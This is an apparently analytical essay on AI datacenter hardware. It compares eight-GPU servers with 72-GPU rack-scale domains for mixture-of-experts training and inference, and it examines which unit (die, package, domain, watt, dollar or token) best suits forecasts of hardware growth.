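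In 2026, Meta's engineers described electricity as the biggest bottleneck, ahead of the supply of accelerators. TrendForce finds that most American power markets can generate enough electricity for approved projects but have trouble delivering it. Some new data centres must wait more than five years for a grid connection, and the largest transformers take four to five years to arrive. TrendForce also reports shortages of memory and CPUs. Patel and colleagues instead emphasise TSMC's limited 3-nanometre capacity, which they say caps accelerator production. A company with a powered site may therefore be waiting for chips, while another has chips on order but no grid connection. Rack density is not the main constraint in any of these accounts.

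Designers can also get around the rack limit by spreading a domain over more racks. Meta does this with copper between two racks, and optical links allow greater distances. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 16 racks and averages only 35 kW per rack. If Rubin Ultra packages draw as much power as Rubin packages, Nvidia's NVL576 will need about 1.8 MW, which would be impractical in one rack but is only 225 kW per rack when spread over its eight racks. Co-packaged optics between the racks would add about 6% to the total, and pluggable modules about 17%. At a site with no spare electricity, operators would have to run fewer accelerators, or run them more slowly, to power the optics.

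## What larger scale-up domains do for training and for inference

A 72-GPU domain is harder to power, cool and repair than nine eight-GPU servers, so it is only worthwhile if it makes each GPU more productive. It often does for large mixture-of-experts models that must respond quickly, where each GPU can generate two to four times as many tokens as a nearly identical chip in one of those servers. The gain is much smaller when only total throughput matters. Training can benefit too, but engineers have more ways to work around a small domain in training than in inference.

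### How many accelerators a job needs

Memory and computation each put a lower bound on the number of accelerators. Xu and colleagues express the bounds as

accelerators for memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ usable memory per accelerator

accelerators for computation = operations in the job ÷ (operations per second per accelerator × time allowed)

A job needs at least the larger of the two numbers. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 405B. They are based on 80% of the HBM being usable and accelerators reaching 40% of their peak speed in training, and they exclude working memory.

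| Task | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights for inference (2 bytes per parameter) | 13 | 6 |
| Hold the training state (16 bytes per parameter) | 102 | 45 |
| Train on 15.6 trillion tokens in 60 days | 18,478 | 8,125 |

Training takes more memory per parameter than inference because the accelerators also store the gradients (the corrections to the weights) and the optimizer's running records. The estimate of 18,478 H100s is close to the more than 16,000 that Meta used.

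Those thousands of GPUs do not all have to share a domain. Sharing one matters for the GPUs that together hold a single copy of the model, because they exchange data most often. Meta used 128 GPUs per copy in training and 16 in inference. In inference, it used tensor parallelism within each of two servers and pipeline parallelism between them, which kept the most frequent exchanges on NVLink.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the memory bound depends on all the parameters, but the computation bound depends mainly on the ones each token uses. Such a model can therefore need many accelerators just to store experts that are idle for most tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 64 GPUs per expert group and 16 pipeline stages, so each copy of the model used 1,024 GPUs. Each expert group spanned eight servers, so much of its traffic had to use the general network. A 72-GPU domain could hold the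 whole group.

### Delay, bandwidth and three kinds of traffic

Xu and colleagues approximate the time for an exchange as

communication time = rounds × delay per round + data ÷ bandwidth

A round is a step that must finish before the next can start. Small messages depend mostly on the first term and large ones on the second.

Extra bandwidth helps decode little because its messages are small. At 10 to 25 milliseconds per token, each exchange in Llama 3.1 405B is limited to 4 to 10 microseconds. Sending its 33 kilobytes would take 0.04 microseconds at NVLink's 900 GB/s and 0.7 microseconds at 50 GB/s. But with a network delay of 16 microseconds, a token's 252 exchanges add 4 milliseconds even if each takes only one round, which is four times what the 4-microsecond limit allows.

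In *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how tensor parallelism performs across servers with four of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs each. Llama 3.1 70B finished a batch sooner on eight GPUs than on four, but beyond 16 the time stayed flat or rose. In a long-answer test, going from eight GPUs to 16 increased communication time about 1.6-fold, which offset the time saved on arithmetic. Their software recovered some of the loss by using fewer rounds of communication between servers, and it made Llama 3.1 405B up to 1.72 times as fast.

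Expert parallelism needs bandwidth as well. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, as a list of 7,168 numbers of two bytes each. If an accelerator handles 512 tokens and all the chosen experts are elsewhere, it sends

512 × 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 58.7 megabytes

The results come back in the same form, which brings the total to 117 megabytes per expert layer. Moving this data in 0.5 to 1 millisecond requires 117 to 235 GB/s per accelerator. NVLink could move it in 0.13 milliseconds, while the kind of 100 GB/s network connection used in a GB300 rack would need 1.2 milliseconds. The next layer cannot start on these tokens until their results return, so a slow link delays the whole model.

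Data parallelism moves more data, but only once per training step. If 16,000 H100s train Llama 3.1 405B at 40% of peak with 16 million tokens per step, a step takes about six seconds. With 128 GPUs per copy, each GPU holds 3.2 billion parameters and sends about 12.7 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients around a ring. At 50 GB/s this takes a quarter of a second, or 4% of the step, and some of it can overlap with computation. Even a delay of 20 microseconds in each of the ring's 248 rounds adds only 5 milliseconds. Putting all 16,000 GPUs on NVLink would save at most 4%. Gradient exchange can usually stay on the scale-out network, which leaves the scale-up domain for tensor and expert parallelism.

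### Training on domains of 8 and 72 GPUs

The Allen Institute for AI has trained very large models on small scale-up domains. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for servers with eight B300 GPUs each. For a model of 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs, the team kept each expert group within a single server and divided the layers into eight pipeline stages. Each GPU performed 858 trillion useful operations per second, about the same as with models of 41 billion to 137 billion parameters. The comparison favors the largest model, which used 8-bit arithmetic while the smaller ones used 16-bit, but the small domain did not prevent efficient training at this size.

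They also ran a 2.38-trillion-parameter model with expert groups of 32 GPUs, so tokens had to cross the general network. Speed fell 20%, to 689 trillion operations per second. This is a weak estimate of the slowdown from leaving the domain, because the run lasted only nine steps, had not settled, and used different communication software.

In another of their tests, which ran a smaller model on four B300s, expert traffic occupied 14.8% of the GPUs' time, so even instantaneous transfers would have raised throughput by at most 17%. Running communication and computation at the same time hides part of the transfer time, but the two compete for the same hardware. In a test on 16 GPUs in two servers, simultaneous transfers slowed the experts' arithmetic by about a quarter, although the two together still finished 22% to 25% sooner than when run one after the other.

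Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Kittens*, measured how long tokens took to reach experts on an NVL72, a 72-GPU domain. Each GPU had 7,168 tokens and sent each one to four random experts. The last column follows from the random routing.

| GPUs in the expert group | Delivery time (microseconds) | Share of the data that leaves its GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 475 | 75% |
| 8 | 559 | 88% |
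| 16 | 603 | 94% |
| 32 | 638 | 97% |
| 64 | 638 | 98% |

When the group grows from 4 GPUs to 64, the transfer time rises by 34% and the share of data leaving its GPU rises by 31%. Nearly all the extra time therefore comes from sending more data, because each GPU holds fewer experts. At 64 GPUs, each one sends about 405 megabytes at roughly 630 GB/s. Over a 100 GB/s network, the same transfer would take at least 4 milliseconds, more than six times as long.

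Complete expert layers behaved similarly. With 4,096 tokens per GPU, a forward and backward pass took between 12% less and 2% more time in groups of 64 GPUs than in groups of 16, depending on the model. Each GPU in the larger group stores a quarter as many experts. For training, the main advantage of a 72-GPU domain is that it frees memory with almost no loss of speed. Engineers can use that memory to run larger batches or to avoid some of the pipeline stages that a smaller domain would require.

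Much of this advantage depends on software. Sul and colleagues found that specialised programs designed for slower networks often performed poorly on an NVL72. In nearly half of their tests, a plain baseline built from standard libraries beat all of them. Their own program raised training speed at Cursor, a coding-tool company, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU on 512 GB300 GPUs. The hardware and the expert groups of 32 stayed the same, so the 41% gain came from software rather than a larger domain.

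The rack's CPUs, however, took 1.46 to 2.97 times as long to start common operations as those in an eight-GPU B300 server, which can leave the GPUs waiting for instructions.

Neither study ran the same training job on both domain sizes. Tao and colleagues warn against comparing their results with those from an NVL72 because the models, software and general networks also differ. The theory and the delivery times suggest that larger domains benefit models with many experts, but they do not show by how much.

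### Expert groups of 4 to 64 GPUs in one rack

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test for inference in *FastAFD*, varying the size of the expert group within a single GB200 NVL72 so that the chips and links stayed the same. They measured decode with three models at 8 bits per weight and gave each GPU as many requests as its memory could hold. The table shows tokens per second per GPU with prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

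| GPUs in the expert group | MiniMax-M2.5 (229 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (235 billion) | Qwen3.5 (397 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,563 | 1,859 | 2,382 |
| 8 | 1,942 | 2,173 | 4,188 |
| 16 | 2,251 | 2,389 | 5,037 |
| 32 | 2,317 | 2,310 | 5,095 |
| 64 | 2,029 | 2,073 | 4,895 |

Across all three models and prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the fastest group size was always 16 or 32 GPUs, which was 22% to 114% faster than a group of four. A group of 64 was slower than the best size every time, and for Qwen3 with the shortest prompts it was also slower than a group of four.

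Memory explains most of this pattern. Qwen3.5's weights take up about 397 gigabytes. If they are nearly all in the experts, each GPU stores about 99 gigabytes in a group of four, 50 in a group of eight, 12 in a group of 32 and 6 in a group of 64. Going from four GPUs to eight frees 50 gigabytes per GPU for the key-value caches of more users. Going from 32 to 64 frees only 6, which is too little to make up for the extra communication.

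An eight-GPU server could already provide the second row of the table. Across all the tests, the best group was only 6% to 23% faster than a group of eight. This is the most direct estimate of what a larger domain adds when throughput is the only goal, but it applies to fairly small models. A trillion-parameter model would leave much less free memory on eight GPUs.

A large domain also lets operators run attention on some GPUs and the experts on others, so the attention GPUs have no experts to store. Fu and colleagues built such a system and found that it was between 1% slower and 17% faster than the best ordinary arrangement. They cite Huawei's use of the same approach on large systems of its own accelerators. The gain could be larger if the experts ran on chips with fast SRAM, such as the Groq accelerators that Nvidia pairs with Vera Rubin racks. They calculate an ideal speedup of up to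 2.48 times per GPU, but this counts only the GPUs and assumes that the experts take no time.

### Eight GPUs and 72 at the same speed per user

Each user of a commercial service expects a certain speed, so providers cannot simply maximise throughput. InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark, therefore compares systems at the same number of tokens per second per user. In most of its tests of DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model, the rack's advantage is much larger than in the sweep by Fu and colleagues.

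| Change of system | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server to GB200 NVL72 | 76 | 2,423 to 5,749 | 2.4 |
| | 120 | 1,111 to 3,988 | 3.6 |
| B300 server to GB300 NVL72 | 73 | 3,748 to 6,969 | 1.9 |
| | 126 | 1,016 to 3,763 | 3.7 |
| B300 server to GB200 NVL72 | 93 | 8,128 to 11,532 | 1.4 |
| | 162 | 1,801 to 4,192 | 2.3 |
| GB200 NVL72 to GB300 NVL72 | 93 | 11,532 to 12,534 | 1.1 |
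| | 162 | 4,192 to 5,394 | 1.3 |

The absolute figures in the upper half of the table are not comparable with those in the lower half, presumably because the prompts or number formats differ. SemiAnalysis's comparisons of the B200 with the GB200 and the B300 with the GB300 come close to isolating the effect of the scale-up domain. The chips differ slightly, since the B200 is about 11% faster in a rack, but that is far too little to explain gains of 1.9 to 3.7 times.

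The lower half separates the effect of the domain from that of the chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB200 NVL72* shows that the older GB200 in the larger domain outperforms the newer B300 in a server. SemiAnalysis uses the same GB200 results when it compares the GB200 and GB300 racks, so the figures can be combined. At 162 tokens per second per user, the larger domain makes a B300 three times as productive (from 1,801 to 5,394), while replacing the GB200 with the GB300 adds only 29%. At 93 tokens per second per user, the larger domain adds 54% and the newer chip adds 9%.

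SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports the largest gap, 4.4-fold at 125 tokens per second per user. Both systems used 4-bit weights and separate GPUs for prefill and decode, but expert groups could have up to 32 GPUs in the GB200 rack and only eight in the B200 servers. The model occupies about 377 gigabytes, including scale factors. If a batch uses every expert, each GPU in a group of eight reads 47 gigabytes of weights per decode step, which takes 5.9 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. In a group of 32, reading the weights takes 1.5 milliseconds.

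At 125 tokens per second, a user receives a token every 8 milliseconds. If each step produces one token, the small group has about 2 milliseconds left for attention, arithmetic and communication, and the large group has 6.5. The large group can therefore serve many more users per GPU before a step exceeds 8 milliseconds. The models in this test drafted several tokens at once, which gives both systems more time per step, so the calculation explains the direction of the result better than its size. Fu and colleagues set no minimum speed, which probably explains much of the difference between their results and these.

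The rack's advantage also makes its tokens cheaper, because a GPU in a rack doesn't cost much more than one in a server. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large operator pays $1.86 an hour to own a GB200, and the firm's token cost figures imply about $1.73 for a B200 in a server. At 76 tokens per second per user, the rack produces a million tokens for $0.09, compared with $0.20 for the servers. Using a newer chip in the rack affects cost less. At 93 tokens per second per user, tokens from the GB200 rack cost 14% less than those from the newer GB300 rack.

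For other models, the rack's advantage depends on the operating point. On the Kimi K2.5 family, which has a trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis measured 2.4 times as many tokens per GPU from the GB200 rack as from B200 servers at 64 tokens per second per user. At 103 tokens per second per user, the B200 servers produced 3% more and were 11% cheaper per token. For the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis reports tokens per second per megawatt at three speeds. The B200 was 25% ahead at the speed with the most simultaneous users, the rack was 65% ahead at the middle speed, and the two were nearly equal at the speed with the fewest users.

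At very high speeds, a system can serve only a few users at a time, and a small group of GPUs, in either a server or a rack, may serve them best. SemiAnalysis' *NVL72* adds that the software coordinating requests can become the bottleneck before the links do, and that racks sometimes provide less throughput per dollar than eight-GPU servers.

Differences in software also affect the results. Peak throughput on Kimi K2.5 was 3.1 times as high on the rack, at 12,587 tokens per second per GPU compared with 4,021. But SemiAnalysis notes that the two tests took place eleven days apart and that the rack used a newly added serving configuration. Some of the gain may therefore come from better tuning.

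### Nvidia's tenfold and thirtyfold claims

When Nvidia launched the GB200 NVL72 in 2024, it claimed up to 30 times the inference performance of the same number of H100s. It later advertised a tenfold gain over the Hopper generation for mixture-of-experts models. Wccftech reports that Nvidia credits the tenfold gain partly to the NVFP4 number format and to software that runs prefill and decode on different GPUs. Converge Digest cites an InferenceX figure of up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt for the GB300 NVL72 compared with Hopper. All these figures combine the effects of a new chip, a shorter number format, newer software and a larger domain.

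Dense peak speed rises fivefold from the H100 in FP8 to the B200 in FP4. If the larger domain contributes another factor of 2.4 to 4.4, as in the DeepSeek R1 tests, a rough estimate of the total gain is 12 to 22 times. A tenfold gain is therefore plausible, but the domain would account for only about a factor of two of it. A thirtyfold gain is harder to reach on these figures, but possible if the systems are compared at a carefully chosen speed. As the older system approaches its maximum speed, its throughput falls towards zero and the ratio can become arbitrarily large.

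The gain was smaller for a model without experts in MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark. On the interactive version of its Llama 3.1 405B test, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 had nearly 50% higher throughput per GPU than its eight-GPU B200 server, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. Unlike the server, the rack ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs. Nvidia called this key to the result, so only part of the gain came from the larger domain itself.

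### A one-time gain or a continuing one

The benefit of moving from 8 GPUs to 72 may have been largely a one-time gain, because 8 were too few for the expert groups of large models and 72 are enough. Once a model fits comfortably, each doubling of the group frees half as much memory per GPU as the one before. The best groups in Fu and colleagues' tests had 16 or 32 GPUs, and DeepSeek R1 on InferenceX used at most 32. Adding GPUs also doesn't increase the bandwidth of each one.

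The argument holds even for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, its weights occupy 1,575 gigabytes. Split evenly across 64 B300s, they would take up 25 gigabytes on each GPU. Doubling the group to 128 would reduce that to 12 gigabytes, freeing only another 4% of each GPU's 288 gigabytes. On this view, Nvidia's planned domains of 144 and 576 packages would bring much smaller gains than the NVL72 did.

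Models are still growing, however. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. A model ten times larger than Kimi K3 would need 15,750 gigabytes for its weights at the same precision. In a group of 64 B300s, that would leave 42 gigabytes per GPU for everything else, compared with 165 in a group of 128. Each GPU in the larger group would have almost four times as much room for users' caches. For a model of that size, going from 72 to 144 packages could matter as much as going from 8 to 72 does now.

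More memory per package would serve the same purpose. GB200 and GB300 racks both have 72 GPUs, but SemiAnalysis found that GB300 racks reached up to 2.83 times the throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro, because 50% more HBM allowed a better division of the work. But Rubin has no more memory per package than the B300, and the HBM shortage may limit Rubin Ultra's memory as well. If memory per package stops growing while models continue to grow, larger domains become more valuable.

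Longer contexts are a weaker reason to expand the domain. They fill memory with key-value caches, but each user's cache normally sits on one GPU, so an operator can add memory by adding separate domains. In Fu and colleagues' divided system, longer prompts favoured more attention GPUs for each expert GPU. With MiniMax-M2.5 and 16,000-token prompts, throughput rose all the way to the full rack of 72 GPUs, but the last step, from 64 GPUs, added only 0.4%. A larger domain would help more with contexts so long that several GPUs must share one user's cache, because those GPUs have to exchange results at every layer.

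When chips speed up more than the links between them, communication takes a larger share of the time. Sul and colleagues calculate that Rubin has 3.5 times the FP8 speed of the GB300 but only 1.67 times the NVLink bandwidth, though other Nvidia figures imply that bandwidth doubles. This imbalance strengthens the case for faster links and for keeping expert traffic off the general network, but it does not by itself favour a scale-up domain larger than the expert group.

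Faster inference also speeds up training that uses reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Decode can account for most of the work. If generation took 70% of the time and a larger domain doubled generation speed, the whole process would take 35% less time.

Whether generation would speed up that much depends on how the trainer organises it. No user is waiting, so the system can use large batches, for which Fu and colleagues found gains of only 6% to 23% over groups of eight. But in synchronous training, every answer in a batch must finish before the weights change, so a few long answers can delay the whole batch. The speed of each answer then matters as it does for a user, and the larger gains on InferenceX are the better guide.

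## Which unit to use in hardware forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a growth rate for computing hardware. For several years before 2024, speed per die, per package and per server rose together because Nvidia's leading GPUs had one die each and its standard servers had eight GPUs, so the choice of unit hardly mattered. These rates have diverged since Blackwell. From the H100 server to the GB200 NVL72, speed rose 11% a year per die and about 310% a year per scale-up domain.

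### From an H100 server to a GB200 NVL72

An eight-GPU H100 server has a dense FP16 peak of 7.9 petaFLOP/s, and a GB200 NVL72 has one of 180. Each was Nvidia's main scale-up domain in its generation. The gain is the product of three factors:

9 (packages) × 2 (dies per package) × 1.26 (speed per die) = 22.7

The next table adds the gains per kilowatt and per dollar. The power figures are Meta's budgets for whole racks, 17.7 kilowatts for one with 16 H100s and 98 kilowatts for one with 72 GB200s. The prices come from the research institute Epoch AI, which puts an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Its figures imply about $37,000 for each GPU in a GB200. The annual rates assume 2.2 years between the H100's release in September 2022 and the first large GB200 sales at the end of 2024.

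| Dense FP16 petaFLOP/s per | H100 server | GB200 NVL72 | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up domain | 7.9 | 180 | 22.7 | 310% |
| Package | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 52% |
| Die | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 11% |
| Kilowatt | 0.89 | 1.84 | 2.1 | 39% |
| Thousand dollars | 0.038 | 0.067 | 1.8 | 29% |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. Meta caps the power of its GB200s, which makes them a few percent slower than their peak. With a rack capacity of 132 kilowatts instead of Meta's budget, the gain per kilowatt falls to 1.5. The prices cover only the GPU modules, and an NVL72 also needs switches and cable cartridges that a server does not. The gain per dollar also depends on the date of the H100's price, and is about 2.1 after inflation against the 2023 price of $30,000.

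The scale-up domain's 22.7-fold gain is the largest number in the table and the worst guide to future gains. Another gain of that size would have brought the next rack to about 4,100 petaFLOP/s. The Vera Rubin NVL72 reaches 288 petaFLOP/s, 1.6 times its predecessor's performance, because it has the same number of packages and dies.

### Published growth rates

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to them. They treated a package with several dies as one GPU. Dense FP16 speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year. However, they could not find prices for about a third of the GPUs. For the fastest GPU of each year, speed grew by 69% a year and speed per watt by 55%.

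Rahman's study for Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found much slower growth, at 36% a year for 16-bit performance. Both studies count each package as one unit, so the gap does not come from counting dies differently. One cause is the studies' choice of products. Epoch AI's dataset covers more than 180 accelerators from many manufacturers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this gives too much weight to rarely used chips.

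The other cause is how each study treats tensor cores. Epoch AI's table lists the V100 twice, at 31 trillion FP16 operations per second on its ordinary circuits and about 120 trillion on its tensor cores. Rahman describes tensor cores and shorter formats as improvements on top of the 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core figure as soon as a GPU has one, so they count the fourfold jump as growth. They argue that the two kinds of circuit compete for the same silicon and belong in one series.

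The study's series also changes format once. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the study uses their FP32 speed for the earlier years. This is reasonable, because programs on those GPUs had to run 16-bit arithmetic on the 32-bit circuits. But FP16 then doubled the speed and tensor cores raised it fourfold, and neither gain can happen again. Spread over 18 years, the two gains account for roughly 17 of the 62 percentage points, which leaves about 45% a year. The 62% rate describes well what buyers of Nvidia GPUs got, but 36% is probably the safer rate to project.

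Huang's law produces a far higher figure because it changes the format along the way. The version that Nvidia presented in 2024 starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second in FP16. It ends with the B200, at 20,000 trillion in FP4 with skipped zeros. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. It breaks down as follows:

4 (format) × 2 (zeros) × 2 (dies) × 66 (dense FP16 speed per die) = 1,056

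Even the factor of 66 includes a one-time gain, since the first tensor cores made the V100 about 6.6 times as fast as the P100 within a year. The remaining factor of 10 took seven years, a per-die gain of 39% a year.

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that the 16-bit speed per watt of leading accelerators doubled about every two years. Epoch AI used quarterly sales estimates for 24 accelerators from 2023 to 2025 to divide the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them. Its trend over the 12 quarters shows performance per dollar growing by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

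This rate is not directly comparable with the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Their figure gives each GPU the same weight and covers 18 years of launches, while Epoch AI's follows spending over three years with one change of Nvidia chip generation. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to Blackwell, so the measured rate depends heavily on the dates studied.

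| What the study measures | Products | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 per GPU | 102 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 62% |
| Dense FP16 per dollar at launch | about two-thirds of the same GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| 16-bit speed per accelerator | many manufacturers | to 2025 | 36% |
| 16-bit speed per watt | leading accelerators | to 2024 | 40% |
| TPP per dollar spent | 24 accelerators, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | 49% |
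| Shortest format, with skipped zeros (Huang's law) | five Nvidia GPUs | 2016–2024 | 138% |

### What a price measure built on TPP counts

Epoch AI measures performance as total processing performance (TPP), the peak number of operations per second times the bit length of each operation. Halving the bit length ordinarily doubles the operations per second, so a manufacturer can't raise TPP just by splitting its multipliers into smaller ones. Each GPU in a GB200, for example, performs 2.5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 5 at 8 bits and 10 at 4 bits, and the product is 40 in each case.

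The B300's extra FP4 circuits do raise its score. Its FP4 peak of 15 petaFLOP/s, multiplied by 4 bits, gives 60, while its FP8 and FP16 speeds still give 40. Epoch AI evidently uses the higher figure, since it rates the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100. The P100 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the ratio is 197 with the FP4 rate but only 132 with the FP16 rate.

This affects the price trend. Epoch AI gives the GB200 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 2.33 times. In dense FP16, the GB300's figure would be 1.55, lower than the GB200's, because the GB300 costs more and is no faster. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Refitting the trend to the same quarterly data, with the GB300 valued at its FP16 speed, lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

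Both rates are valid, because a customer who serves models in FP4 can use the extra circuits, while one who trains in BF16 cannot. The difference between the rates will grow with Rubin, whose FP4 and FP8 peaks both give a product of 140. That is 2.3 times the B300's product and 3.5 times the B200's, whereas Rubin's FP16 performance is 1.6 times that of either chip. Forecasters should therefore expect another rapid rise in TPP per dollar as Rubin sales grow, unless Rubin's price rises as much as its TPP.

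### Growth without shorter numbers

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their own trends will last, because shorter number formats and added dies are short-term solutions with diminishing returns. The simplest way to exclude further format gains is to extend a trend in one fixed format. The next table extends such a trend over four years, the time from the H100 to Rubin, and then also holds the number of dies per package constant.

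| Basis of the forecast | Growth per year | Gain in four years | Per year, fixed die count | Gain, fixed die count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia FP16 trend, 2007–2025 | 62% | 6.9 | 56% | 5.9 |
| 16-bit trend, all manufacturers | 36% | 3.4 | 26% | 2.5 |
| H100 to Rubin, dense FP16 | 42% | 4.0 | 19% | 2.0 |
| H100 to Rubin, dense FP8 | 72% | 8.8 | 45% | 4.4 |
| Manufacturing and die area only | 14–16% | 1.7–1.8 | 8–10% | 1.4 |

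The first two rows assume that the number of dies doubled once during each trend, over 18 years in the first row and over the nine years since 2016 in the second. This is rough, particularly for manufacturers other than Nvidia. The third and fourth rows assume that the next four years repeat the last four. The bottom row uses two factors from Dally's breakdown of the gain from 2012 to 2024: 2.5 to 3 from better manufacturing and 2 from larger die area. It attributes the factor of 2 to the second die and assumes no further gain from larger instructions or from skipping zeros.

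Removing the extra die barely changes the long trend, because the number of dies per package doubled only at the very end. Continuing the trend would depend more on packaging than this suggests. If speed per die keeps doubling every four years, a 6.9-fold gain by 2030 requires about seven dies per package, compared with two in Rubin, while the 36% trend requires only three or four. TSMC's planned 14-reticle package would have room for seven, but at Rubin's power per die they would draw about 8 kilowatts. Nvidia has reportedly given up on using even four dies in Rubin Ultra.

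The H100 and Rubin rows show that the choice of a fixed format also affects the forecast. Rubin is much faster in FP8 than in FP16, so the same chip supports a forecast of 42% growth a year in FP16 or 72% in FP8. FP8 is the better choice for predicting performance on workloads that already use it, but part of its growth comes from Nvidia favouring short formats over FP16, which can't continue indefinitely.

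A forecast based on AMD's figures gives similar results. *DHFP-PE* (2026), a paper on arithmetic circuits for AI, describes a doubling about every two years up to 2025, driven mainly by higher-precision arithmetic. It forecasts a doubling about every year after that, with low-precision formats. Without those formats, then, growth would be 41% a year instead of 100%. If the number of dies doubled every four years, as Nvidia's did, the added dies would account for about half of the 41%.

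An older model, from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicts that the FP32 speed of GPUs will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second. It combines estimates of how small transistors can become with data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, in which transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all progress in FP32 speed. AMD's MI300X, at about 160 trillion, is already within the predicted range. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 on tensor cores as single precision, and by that measure the GB200, at 1,200 trillion, has passed the upper limit.

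The model therefore works better as a limit on ordinary circuits than on GPUs as a whole. It has no variable for die count, and its data end before Nvidia's two-die packages. A package of ten dies could presumably reach ten times a single die's ceiling without smaller transistors.

A reasonable forecast for dense FP16 speed per package is growth of about 20% to 40% a year until 2030. The lower end applies if packages stay at two dies and the upper end if they reach four.

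### Matching the unit to the question

Speed per die shows what manufacturing and circuit design achieve. It suits questions about supply, since a forecaster can multiply the number of wafers TSMC processes by the good dies per wafer and the speed of each die. Comparisons require dies of similar size, which rules out most comparisons between manufacturers. Extra power also inflates the figure, and each Rubin die has about 1,150 watts available, compared with 700 for the H100 die.

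The package determines how much memory sits next to the processors, so it is the natural unit for estimating how many GPUs a model needs. It is a poor unit for forecasting total supply, which would hardly change if Nvidia put two dies in each Rubin Ultra package instead of four.

The rack or scale-up domain is a useful unit for forecasting how large a model can run with fast responses. Its growth is a poor measure of growth in the world's total computing capacity, because nine H100 servers already contained 72 GPUs. Faster links between the GPUs made some work more efficient but added no arithmetic capacity. The domain's ninefold growth in GPU packages may also have been largely a one-time gain.

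Performance per watt is the unit for predicting total computing when electricity sets the limit, as it does at many sites. But its past growth rate of 40% a year has not held in FP16. Between the H100 and Rubin, dense FP16 speed per watt of maximum package power rose by only 23% in four years, or 5% a year. In FP8 it rose 2.7-fold, or 28% a year. At 40% a year, both would have risen 3.8-fold.

A comparison of old and new systems also needs the same kind of power figure for both, because manufacturers' ratings, operators' power budgets and measured consumption can differ by a third or more.

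Performance per dollar is the right unit for a forecast of spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending rose 2.7-fold from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought per quarter grew 6.6-fold. This calculation does not involve the number of dies or racks. Putting more dies in a package raises its performance and usually its price, so it helps only to the extent that performance per dollar rises.

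However, prices can change without any technical progress. The H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025, although the chip stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because it values Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers and Nvidia's at a price that includes Nvidia's profit. An outside buyer of TPUs would probably see a smaller gain. If Google gained market share, average performance per dollar would also rise, even if no chip improved.

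### Counting tokens instead of operations

A company that serves a model cares about tokens per dollar or per kilowatt-hour at an acceptable speed, and few customers want floating-point operations for their own sake. Measures based on tokens reflect whatever memory, links and larger domains contribute, and they do not depend on what a vendor calls a GPU.

Peak arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) has misled forecasters by both overstating and understating progress. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Generating text (decode) depends heavily on bandwidth, so FLOP/s overstated progress there. More recently, FLOP/s has understated progress. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using this index and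 sales data, Li estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* adds that FLOP/s figures become harder to compare as designs move away from GPUs and TPUs. Cerebras' wafers, for example, are weak in dense arithmetic for their price but very fast at decode.

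Output measures are weak because factors other than hardware also affect them. The step from the GB300 to Vera Rubin shows how widely the results can range.

| Measure | Vera Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|
| Dense FP16 peak per package | 1.6 |
| Dense FP4 peak per package | 2.3 |
| Training speed in MLPerf | up to 2 |
| Tokens per kilowatt, Kimi K3 | 11 |
| Tokens per GPU, same test | 28 |
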